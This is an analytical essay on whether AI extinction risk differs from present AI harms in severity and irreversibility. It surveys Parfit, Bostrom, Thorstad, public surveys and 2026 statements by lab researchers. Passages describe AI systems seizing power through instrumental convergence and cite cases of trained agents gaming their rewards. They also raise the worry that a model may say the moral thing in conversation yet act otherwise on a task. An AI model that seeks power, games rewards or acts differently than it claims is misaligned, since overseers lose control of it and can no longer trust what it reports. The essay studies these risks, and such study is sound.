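# Irreversibility and severity as grounds for treating AI extinction risk as a separate problem

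## The argument, its terms and the dispute it belongs to

Artificial intelligence already harms people, for example through biased decisions or fabricated videos that mislead voters. Some researchers also think that far more capable systems could one day cause human extinction. Many of them treat this possibility as a separate problem from existing harms because extinction would kill everyone and nobody could reverse it. Their critics answer that present injustices are also severe, and that unjust institutions can become permanent too.

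Set out in steps, the argument for separateness runs as follows.

1. A catastrophe caused by AI could kill everyone.
2. That loss would be greater than any bounded harm, meaning any harm, however grave, that leaves people and institutions able to respond, compensate and learn.
3. Nobody could repair the loss or learn from it.
4. Extinction risk from AI therefore needs methods of its own and a priority of its own.

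Premise 1 has its own literature. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, bases it on two claims. The first is that people could, fairly soon, build a machine vastly better than a human at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. The second is that such a machine may put other goals ahead of human welfare unless its builders make sure that its goals fit human values. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, give a longer version of the argument. It relies on the theses that a system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals and that almost any intelligent system will tend towards certain subgoals, some of them hostile to human interests. They conclude only that people could build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence, and they decline to assign a probability.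 They think it even less likely that AI would cause extinction directly, by reaching and killing everyone, than indirectly, by wrecking the conditions people need to live.

### What "separate" can mean

Step 4 packs several claims together, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from people attacking one while others defend another.

The value claim is that extinction is at least an order of magnitude worse than bounded harms, as the philosopher Derek Parfit held when he compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. The methods claim is that engineers and regulators cannot make AI safe from extinction risk in the usual way, by studying failures and correcting for them. The priority claim is that extinction risk should have its own share of money, talent and public attention, perhaps the largest.

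A person can hold any one of these without the others. Someone who thinks extinction is immeasurably worse than a bounded harm may still expect testing, incident reports and legal liability to be the best protection against it, because they think a system able to kill everyone would fail in smaller ways first. Someone else may think extinction is only as bad as the roughly eight billion deaths it would involve, and still want new methods because nobody could try again afterward.

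Priority does not follow from value alone either. An outcome can be extremely bad and still deserve no money if it is too unlikely or if nobody knows how to make it less likely. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist whom Häggström quotes, dismisses existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, the value claim could be true and have no practical consequence.

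The priority claim can also be defended without the value claim. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) argues that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, or 0.1% of the people now alive. He leaves out future generations and gives extinction no special moral status, so a health ministry could use the same arithmetic for a vaccine.

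### Bostrom's terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential for desirable development. An existential catastrophe occurs if either of these happens. In the argument above, "extinction" has the narrower meaning that all human beings die and leave no descendants or successors that count as human. Vold and Harris report that nearly all scholars in the field count extinction as existential, but very few restrict the term to extinction. Gowers does, using "x-risk" only for extinction by AI, so two people can compare figures for "existential risk" that refer to different events.

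Bostrom uses three variables to describe how serious a risk is. Scope is the size of the population at risk. Severity is how badly the disaster would hurt that population. Probability is how likely the disaster is, on the most reasonable judgement of the evidence now available.

Risks can be placed on a grid by scope and severity. Scope has five levels: personal, local (a region or a distinct group), global, trans-generational (numerous generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity has three: imperceptible (barely noticeable), endurable (significant damage that does not ruin quality of life) and crushing (death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life). Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing. For a given probability, a risk becomes more serious as its scope or severity increases.

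Genocide appears on the same grid, at crushing severity and local scope. It had much the same place in the smaller grid of Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which classed both a recession and a genocide as local risks but called the recession "endurable" and the genocide "terminal". Bostrom allows for a severity beyond crushing only in a footnote to the 2013 paper, which describes conditions much worse than death as "hellish". On the ordinary scale, then, the victims of a genocide suffer as severe a harm as the victims of extinction would, but extinction affects more people and more generations. In these terms, anyone who calls extinction "more severe" than every present injustice is mostly talking about scope, and saying so could remove much needless offence from the debate.

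The grid has no separate axis for irreversibility, but its definitions partly cover it. Crushing severity includes death and permanent loss, and a harm can hardly reach almost all future generations if an early generation reverses it. A reader still cannot tell from a disaster's box in the grid how reversible that disaster is.

Bostrom also divides existential catastrophes into four classes, which he defines in terms of "technological maturity". He uses the term to mean productive capacity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

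| Class | What happens | Forms or examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | A disaster that kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Collapse without recovery; a lasting plateau; endless cycles of collapse and recovery |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally flawed way that nobody can later put right | Mature technology that never serves good ends; a good start that cannot last |
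| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good | A hostile encounter with extraterrestrials |

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which need not be biologically human. If a machine civilisation killed every person and carried on doing science, that outcome might therefore fall outside his first class. He uses a related case, in which machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence, as an example of flawed realization. The death of all human beings, as described in premise 1, could therefore belong to either class, depending on what the machines did next and whether they were conscious.

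Bostrom considers the other three classes comparable in seriousness to extinction, and complains that most earlier discussion had looked at extinction alone. His rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe of any class. This fits awkwardly with treating extinction as a separate category, and is compatible with the critics' point about permanent injustice. He also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, so Premise 2 needs an argument, and people can reject that argument without misunderstanding the term.

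Bostrom uses "probability" to mean roughly the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have, given current evidence. In this sense, a cave is unsafe for you if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. He adds that the estimate should include the chance that the analysis is mistaken. Suppose a study puts the risk of some disaster at one in a million, the study has a one in a hundred chance of containing a serious flaw, and the true risk, given the flaw, is one in a thousand. The possible flaw then contributes one in a hundred thousand, ten times the study's own figure. Allowing for error in this way mostly raises tiny estimates, because they have little room to fall, but it could raise or lower an estimate of 10%.

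### AI ethics, AI safety and the statement of 2023

Two research communities study these questions. AI ethics deals with the harms of systems already in use, including misinformation, loss of privacy, energy use, and bias and its effects on social justice. AI safety deals mainly with what happens once AI can compete with humanity for control, and with how to prevent a catastrophe then. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, stresses that the boundary between the fields is loose. He also wants people to stop calling AI ethics "near-term" and AI safety "long-term", since many experts now expect the decisive developments within years.

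Relations between the AI safety and AI ethics communities are poor. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was new to safety research in 2022, said that he had until recently thought the two names meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this is exaggerated but contains more truth than one would wish. The main grievance is about attention and resources, which many in AI ethics believe talk of extinction takes away from their own work.

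That grievance grew louder in the spring of 2023, when two open letters on the dangers of advanced AI drew wide publicity. The non-profit Center for AI Safety published one of them on 30 May, a single sentence calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", with nuclear war and pandemics as the examples. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisation kept the text short to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern.

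The sentence asserts much less than the four-step argument. It makes only a mild priority claim, placing AI risk "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, not above them. It does not mention irreversibility or future generations. On methods, the press release tends to contradict step 4, since it presents international cooperation against nuclear war as a precedent for AI. The release also calls it crucial to address the harm AI is already doing. Someone who rejects both the value claim and the methods claim could have signed in good conscience.

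### The statements of September 2026

The dispute reached a far larger public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and said he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and makes itself more capable. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake, and objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

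Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. GDN Online notes that Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low and did not explain how future ones would cause extinction.

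A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a phrase that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes with the other posts. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks with some exasperation what could be similarly bad. Bostrom's other three classes are one answer, though Marks did not say whether he had them in mind.

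Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, held by someone who knows the technology well and has seen more of it than the public has. It is not a measured frequency, and no established model produced it. Nor is it Anthropic's official estimate, as Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out. In Bostrom's terms it is one informed person's attempt at what the ideally reasonable observer would believe. Hinton, who has called 10% "not unreasonable", also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", a remark that Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, takes as his text. (P(doom) is insiders' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

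Harford's own concern is that such numbers are hard to check. Forecasters normally earn trust by setting a deadline and waiting to see whether they were right, but after extinction nobody would be left to check. Survival would also be weak evidence. If one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance this decade and another gives it 1%, they give survival 90% and 99%, so survival favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.1. Smaller disasters do leave evidence, and Harford describes a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast a range of them. They put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of the world's population at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Killing everyone would include killing a tenth, so those forecasts imply that the chance of extinction by AI before 2050 is also below 5%. Hubinger's estimate is more than twice that, for a period less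 than half as long. The two sides disagree substantially, and neither has a track record on events of this kind.

The figure also means something different to the public. People used to stating their beliefs as percentages take such a number to mean something like "unlikely but far from impossible". Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just “a report of subjective uncertainty”*, observes that most listeners know probabilities from rain forecasts and surgery odds, and assume that an expert reached this one by some well-understood procedure too. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the number carries a scientific authority that isn't justified. She is right that it rests on judgement, which is a reason to hold it tentatively but doesn't support any particular lower number.

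Some critics suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. That motive seems unlikely for Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Hubinger still works there, but admitting that one's employer has no plan would be an odd way to promote it.

How much the probability estimate matters depends on the value claim. Someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive gets 800 million expected deaths from a 10% risk and 8,000 from a one-in-a-million risk, which is fewer than many bounded harms cause in a year. That person's level of concern depends almost entirely on whether Hubinger's estimate is roughly right. Someone who also counts all the generations that extinction would prevent may find even a one-in-a-million risk alarming.

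## Severity: why extinction is said to be worse than any bounded harm

The main source of the value claim is a comparison near the end of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asks the reader to imagine peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank peace best and the death of everyone worst. Parfit asks whether the step from peace to 99% or the step from 99% to 100% is bigger.

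About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the 99% war would kill 8.1 billion and the total war would kill another 82 million. Judged by deaths alone, the step from peace to the 99% war is far worse than the step from there to the total war. Parfit expected most people to judge this way, and he thought they were badly wrong. Survivors of the 99% war could recover, though it might take centuries, whereas the total war would leave nobody to recover. The Earth should stay habitable for something like another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the last 82 million deaths would also prevent nearly all the history that people might have had.

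For Parfit to be right, that lost future must be worth more than about eight billion lives, because the step from peace to 99% kills about that many more people than the step from 99% to 100%. People who count future lives equally will probably think it is worth that much, while those who count only people who already exist will think it can't be. On Bostrom's grid, this disagreement is about scope, since the last 82 million victims suffer no worse a fate than the rest.

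### Equivalence views and further-loss views

Philosophers distinguish the process of dying out from the state of the world afterwards, when no people exist. On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and shortened lives that the process involves. On a further-loss view, the absence of people afterwards is also bad.

Someone with an equivalence view can still regard extinction by AI as the worst catastrophe possible, because no other could kill as many people. It might also involve a special kind of suffering, since people in a disaster usually comfort each other with the thought that humanity will survive. But if everyone freely decided not to have children and humanity died out over a century, someone with this view would see nothing to regret. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick disagreed, calling a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable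 crimes".

People with further-loss views differ over what the loss is. For Parfit and Bostrom it is mainly the good lives that nobody would live. Others point to unfinished science, or to the end of music, families and jokes. The intuition that extinction would be the worst outcome is hard to explain. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, accepts three points that the philosopher Jeff McMahan makes towards an explanation, but argues that a fourth, critical point lacks support.

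### What people say when asked

Parfit guessed right about most people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of his comparison to 1,251 people in Britain. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations, and they replaced 99% with 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst (78% to 90%, depending on the group) then said which of the two differences was greater.

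A control group read the comparison alone. One group read about zebras instead of people, and another about a catastrophe that made people sterile without killing them. A "salience" group read a reminder that humanity could have a long future after a partial catastrophe but none after extinction. A "utopia" group read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share who judged the step to extinction the greater one, which Schubert and colleagues describe as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

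| Version | UK public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The American results follow the British pattern, except that the sterility version does not differ clearly from the control. Changing 99% to 80% should have made people more likely to agree with Parfit, because extinction now adds 20% of the population to the death toll instead of 1%. Someone counting only deaths would judge the step from no deaths to 80% to be four times as bad as the step from 80% to extinction, where the original figures would have made it 99 times as bad. Three quarters of the British control group still judged the first step to be worse.

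Schubert and colleagues think people feel for the victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and salience results fit that explanation, though a bold-type reminder to consider the long-term consequences also hints at the answer the experimenter hopes for. Half of the British participants who read the reminder still did not find extinction uniquely bad, so forgetting the long term can't fully explain their judgments. The utopia version asks participants to assume a wonderful future, and a person can agree that losing it would be terrible without expecting the real future to resemble it.

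Researchers have since surveyed people on related questions, though not Parfit's. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. Between 66% and 70% of each group said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Most of the others called it neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% called it good. In the 2022 American survey, the median estimate of its probability was 5%, and the median probability at which respondents thought prevention should become society's highest priority was 30%. In the Chinese survey, the medians were 15% and 40%.

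When the 2024 group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above transport and car crashes. Yet 63% of the 2022 group had agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority when they saw that statement by itself.

Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk of death for everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median probability they required before putting extinction first from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not change their choices between extinction and other issues. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some took a short course in expected value (multiplying how bad an outcome is by how likely it is), but their priorities ended up no different from everyone else's. Parfit may still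 be right, but these opinions are a reason not to present his view as common sense.

### From a billion years to 10^16 lives

Bostrom estimated how much human life extinction would prevent. He assumed that humanity never leaves the Earth, that the population stays at one billion, and that the planet remains habitable for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom called this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers, either of which would make the total vastly larger.

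Bostrom multiplied these 10^16 lives by a reduction in risk of one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by that amount would be worth 10^8 lives, or a hundred million, in expectation. By this calculation, hardly anything else a person could do would be worth as much. He had written earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk.

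Bostrom's Maxipok rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, turns this view into practical advice. He means it only for people pursuing the impartial good, so it does not require parents to neglect their children. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi restate the rule and argue that it fails even for people who put the far future first.

### A difference of degree or of kind

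Even a loss of 10^16 lives differs from a bounded harm only in degree. About 1.2 million wars would add up to the same loss if each killed 99% of a population the size of today's, 8.1 billion, and was followed by full recovery. That number is very large but finite, so anyone who reasons this way has accepted that enough bounded harms would together be as bad as extinction.

If extinction were truly different in kind from bounded harms, no number of them could outweigh it. Some philosophers come closer to this view by adding a value other than anyone's welfare. Johann Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, somewhat as a great work of art is. Samuel Scheffler thinks the value of humanity gives people reasons to continue the chain of generations. According to Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, extinction would wrong past people who made grave sacrifices for their descendants.

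Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, raises a problem for such additions. He imagines an endless future in which every life is just barely not worth living, then improves one life at a time until every life is just barely worth living. At some point, continued existence becomes better than extinction. If only welfare counts, that happens when the good in people's lives begins to outweigh the bad. If humanity has extra value, it can happen earlier, when life is still bad on balance for the people living it. A defender could count the extra value only once lives are good enough, but Fanciullo considers any such restriction arbitrary.

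That objection doesn't rule out a modest extra value. Many people might accept a slightly bad future over none, especially if they share Frick's and Scheffler's concerns. But a large enough harm could still outweigh a modest value. A value that nothing could outweigh would make an eternity of misery better than extinction, which hardly anyone believes. Kaczmarek and Beard do identify a wrong distinct from killing the living, which is breaking faith with the dead, but showing that this wrong is large compared with eight billion deaths would take a further argument.

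### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad grants most of the ethical assumptions but disputes the calculations. He assumes that additional happy lives make the world better, and still finds that Bostrom and others overstate the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude.

His first objection concerns cumulative risk. Bostrom's small reduction is in the risk that humanity dies out at any time in the next billion years, and people today control very little of that risk. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long, the risk per century would have to average about two in a million. Many who worry about the long term put the risk for this century alone at 15% to 20%. The seemingly tiny improvement would therefore require making the world roughly a hundred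 thousand times safer and keeping it that way.

The expected size of the future also depends on background risk, because people saved from AI may die in an engineered pandemic a century later. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect four more centuries (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on). Bostrom's scenario has a billion lives in each century, so the expected future shrinks from 10^16 lives to four billion. At a risk of 1% per century, it is about 10^11. Four billion is less than the eight billion that Parfit's comparison requires, so on these assumptions the majority in the experiments was right. With a 20% risk but ten billion lives per century, the expected future is 40 billion lives and Parfit's conclusion holds again, but by a factor of five rather than a million.

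Thorstad applies both corrections to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion programme that would achieve a 1% relative reduction in the risk of extinction from biological causes. If that risk is 2% per century, the top of their range, and 10^16 years of life are at stake, the programme saves 2 × 10^12 years of life in expectation, at 12.5 cents each. Thorstad instead supposes that the programme lowers the risk only in this century, and that the total risk from all causes is 20% per century. The programme then saves about 10^9 years of life, at $250 each. He estimates that good global health charities save a year of life for about $100. His corrections therefore take the programme from 800 times as cost-effective as those charities to 40% as cost-effective.

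The last correction is to population. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and fertility in most rich countries has been below replacement for decades. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then fall. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which, if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That is about three times the deaths in the 99% war, which is enough to support Parfit's claim but far too few to support Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives. Thorstad admits that projecting fertility over centuries is unreliable, but assuming a population of one billion for a billion years is hardly more reliable.

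Parfit's comparison also depends on the population recovering, which Alexandrie and Eden (2025) question in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*. In standard economic models, how many children people have depends on their wages and wealth, which depend on how much capital there is per worker. If a war destroys half the people and half the capital, capital per worker stays the same. Each survivor then has as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population stays permanently at half of what it would have been. By the same reasoning, Parfit's 99% war eliminates 99% of all future lives if it also destroys 99% of the capital. The difference between peace and the 99% war is then 99 times the difference between that war and extinction, even when all future generations are counted.

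I would not rely on a model of parental choice for a world of 82 million survivors, let alone for the next million years, and Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their estimates literally. If natural resources limit the population, as Thomas Malthus thought, survivors would have more resources per person and their numbers would recover. Most economists consider Malthus's model a poor description of modern fertility, though it could become relevant again. Parfit's conclusion depends heavily on the empirical assumption that the population would return to its former size.

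### Why a higher risk need not make prevention more valuable

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) uses a simple model to challenge the intuition that making a century safer is more valuable the more dangerous the century is. In the model, each century of human existence has value v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r, counting this century and all that may follow. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so its value is fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence whether r is 20% or 2%, and removing that risk entirely is worth only one century.

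The result changes if later centuries are better than this one, perhaps because more people live in them. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% (from 20% to 18%, say), measured in centuries like the present one.

| How value grows | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
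| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | about 5 million |

Astronomical values for preventing extinction appear only in cases where the world is already fairly safe. People who think extinction is likely and that preventing it is astronomically valuable therefore need to explain how both can be true.

Their best explanation is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", an idea often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, risk is high now because technology has advanced faster than wisdom, but it will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after that. If humanity survives this century, it will then last about 10,000 more on average. Cutting the present risk from 20% to 18% therefore adds an average of 200 centuries, two thousand times as much as in the model with constant risk.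 Thorstad thinks the hypothesis lacks good support. Someone who expects a well-behaved superintelligence to protect people from every other danger will find it easier to believe, but then the astronomical value also depends on that forecast.

Even without a time of perils, fv is large. A tenth of a century for everyone alive is about 80 billion years of life. Thorstad's model lowers the value of preventing extinction to a size that governments can compare with that of other large public goods.

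### Tiny probabilities

Suppose Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 lives holds up after all these corrections. A one-in-a-quadrillion reduction in the risk of losing them is then worth ten lives, and a rescuer should let nine people drown to secure it. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of an enormous gain override everything else. Many take this result as a sign of a mistake, either in multiplying such small probabilities by such large values or in trusting the probabilities at all.

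In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead says the priority of reducing existential risk depends on four claims, all of which he accepts: that it matters that people exist in the future, that extra periods of flourishing do not matter less and less, that future benefits should not be discounted, and that we should maximise expected value when the stakes are high and the odds low. A reader who rejects any of these claims may reach a different conclusion about priorities.

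Other defenders say the objection doesn't apply, because the risk from AI isn't tiny. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% chance of catastrophe in 2023, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. None of these figures is for extinction alone, but someone who puts the risk at one in a billion still disagrees with many well-informed people.

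This reply works better for governments than for individuals. Whether a choice is fanatical depends on how much it changes the probability, not on how high the probability was to start with. If a treaty could cut a 10% risk to 5%, supporting it requires no unusual decision theory. A single donor to a safety laboratory may change the same risk by one part in a billion, and the fanaticism objection still applies if that donor's reasons depend on 10^16 future lives.

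### Counting only people now alive

The simplest way to avoid the dispute is to count only people alive today. A 1% risk to 8.2 billion people is 82 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. Gowers reasons this way, and so do Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which governments apply to other policies, already justifies doing much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. In their view, the argument from future generations "overshoots" because it would require governments to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minute reductions in risk, and a democratic government can't adopt that as policy.

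If future generations are left out, extinction is worse than other disasters only because it kills more people. A 1% chance of extinction is then about as bad as a 1.01% chance of Parfit's 99% war. Leaving out future generations also removes the case for maxipok and most of the reason to worry about very small risks. There is still a strong case for spending money on a risk of 1% or even 0.1%, if there are ways to reduce it.

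Counting only people now alive can even favour building superintelligence quickly, since they will all die at some point and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy at any risk of death up to 97%. That model ignores who gets the extra years and whether each added year is worth less than the one before, so Bostrom adds others that take more into account. In an online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only the living is the correct stance, but thought it could form part of a more plausible view.

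His paper is a problem for anyone who leaves out future generations to make the case for caution less controversial, because leaving them out also weakens that case. Future people lose little if safe superintelligence arrives fifty years late, but many people now alive would not live to see it. Someone who counts only the living must weigh the 82 million expected deaths against whatever lives faster progress would save, and that calculation depends on hopes for medicine that are as speculative as the fears of extinction.

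### Doubts about the probability

Every version of the argument that counts only people now alive depends directly on the size of the risk, and Thorstad also questions how large that risk is. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines a common argument that advanced AI would seize power because power helps with almost any goal. He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that most intelligent agents would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

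For useful power to lead to catastrophe, then, AI systems must have drastically wrong goals. Thorstad grants that training often produces somewhat wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. But these were simple systems, and he thinks language models understand human morality far better. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

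That exchange is weak evidence, because a model can describe the right action in a conversation and do something else when it has a task to finish. The worry is whether a superintelligence would care what humans consider wrong, since nobody doubts that it would know. Thorstad's logical point is stronger. Proving that power is useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will take it whatever the consequences. Anyone who puts the risk at 10% or more needs another reason to be confident that it will, such as evidence of how capable systems behave.

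Benthall raises a different doubt. He divides risk into a hazard, the value exposed to it, and how vulnerable that value is. He grants that the exposure is immense, since it could include every human life until the sun burns out, but objects that "AI" is too vague to be the hazard. If AI helps somebody design a virus, the virus is the hazard, and somebody might build it a little later without AI. A person could accept everything Parfit says about the stakes and still conclude from this argument that the money should go to epidemiology and nuclear disarmament. The argument is weaker for an AI that acts on its own, because people would have to stop the system itself.

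## Irreversibility: why having no second attempt is said to demand other methods

Most of the methods people use against dangers other than extinction start from a failure. When an airliner crashes, investigators recover the flight recorders, work out the cause and publish it. The manufacturer repairs the fault in every aircraft of that type, regulators write a new rule, and courts make careless companies pay. Flying became safe largely because people repeated this cycle many times, learning from crashes that killed early passengers.

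Bostrom argued in 2002 that the usual reactive approach to risk, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it, can't work for extinction because nobody would be left to learn. For existential risks he wanted a proactive approach, in which people foresee new kinds of danger and bear the cost of preventing them before any has occurred. He expected this to be hard because human instincts and institutions developed through long experience with wild animals, epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, none of which ended the species.

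A proactive regime can act sooner than a court that waits for an injury, but it has to restrain people who have not yet hurt anybody. With no injury required as evidence, whoever runs the regime can easily abuse it. Bostrom's example is a form of nanotechnology that would let its owners build self-copying devices able to destroy the biosphere. If a state refused to regulate the technology and persuasion failed, he thought other states could rightly attack it first. He wanted them to use no more force than necessary, suggested compensating the population, and admitted that dictators could misuse the surveillance he favoured. But the attackers would decide for themselves how much force was necessary, and if no catastrophe followed, they could credit the attack. The critique *Democratising Risk* lists a readiness for "exceptional actions" among the defining ideas of what it calls the techno-utopian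 approach.

### What is lost when nobody survives

Regulators and insurers usually estimate a risk by counting how often the event has happened. Human extinction has never happened. Our species has survived for about 3,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something nobody has yet observed, gives a risk of about one in 3,000 per century. That estimate covers hazards that were present all along, such as volcanoes and asteroids. The record has no bearing on AI, because none of those centuries contained a machine more capable than people.

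Even for natural hazards, the past record may be misleading. Suppose disasters sterilise nearly every planet like the Earth before intelligent life appears. If there are enough such planets, a few escape by luck, and observers exist only on those. They would find an unbroken record of survival whether such disasters were rare or common. Bostrom concluded that past survival might not be a reason to expect more of it, though he added that the theory of such selection effects was unfinished. The bias matters less for AI because there is no comparable record to misinterpret.

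When people can't count past cases, they have to rely on theory and forecasting. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't test this safely, so they calculated that it would not, and they were right. Nine years later, the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, as Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Theory can therefore replace trial and error, but it can also fail the first time it is used. Nuclear physicists in the 1950s also understood their bombs far better than anyone understands how a large AI model works.

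The prospect of paying compensation makes companies careful, but after extinction no court could make anyone pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion, the value investors put on OpenAI in 2025, takes a 1% risk of killing all 8.2 billion people. At only $1 million per life, the expected harm is $82 trillion. The company cannot lose more than it owns, so even if courts survived, its expected loss would be just $5 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it also arises with oil spills and dam failures. With extinction, the company's expected liability falls from $5 billion to zero.

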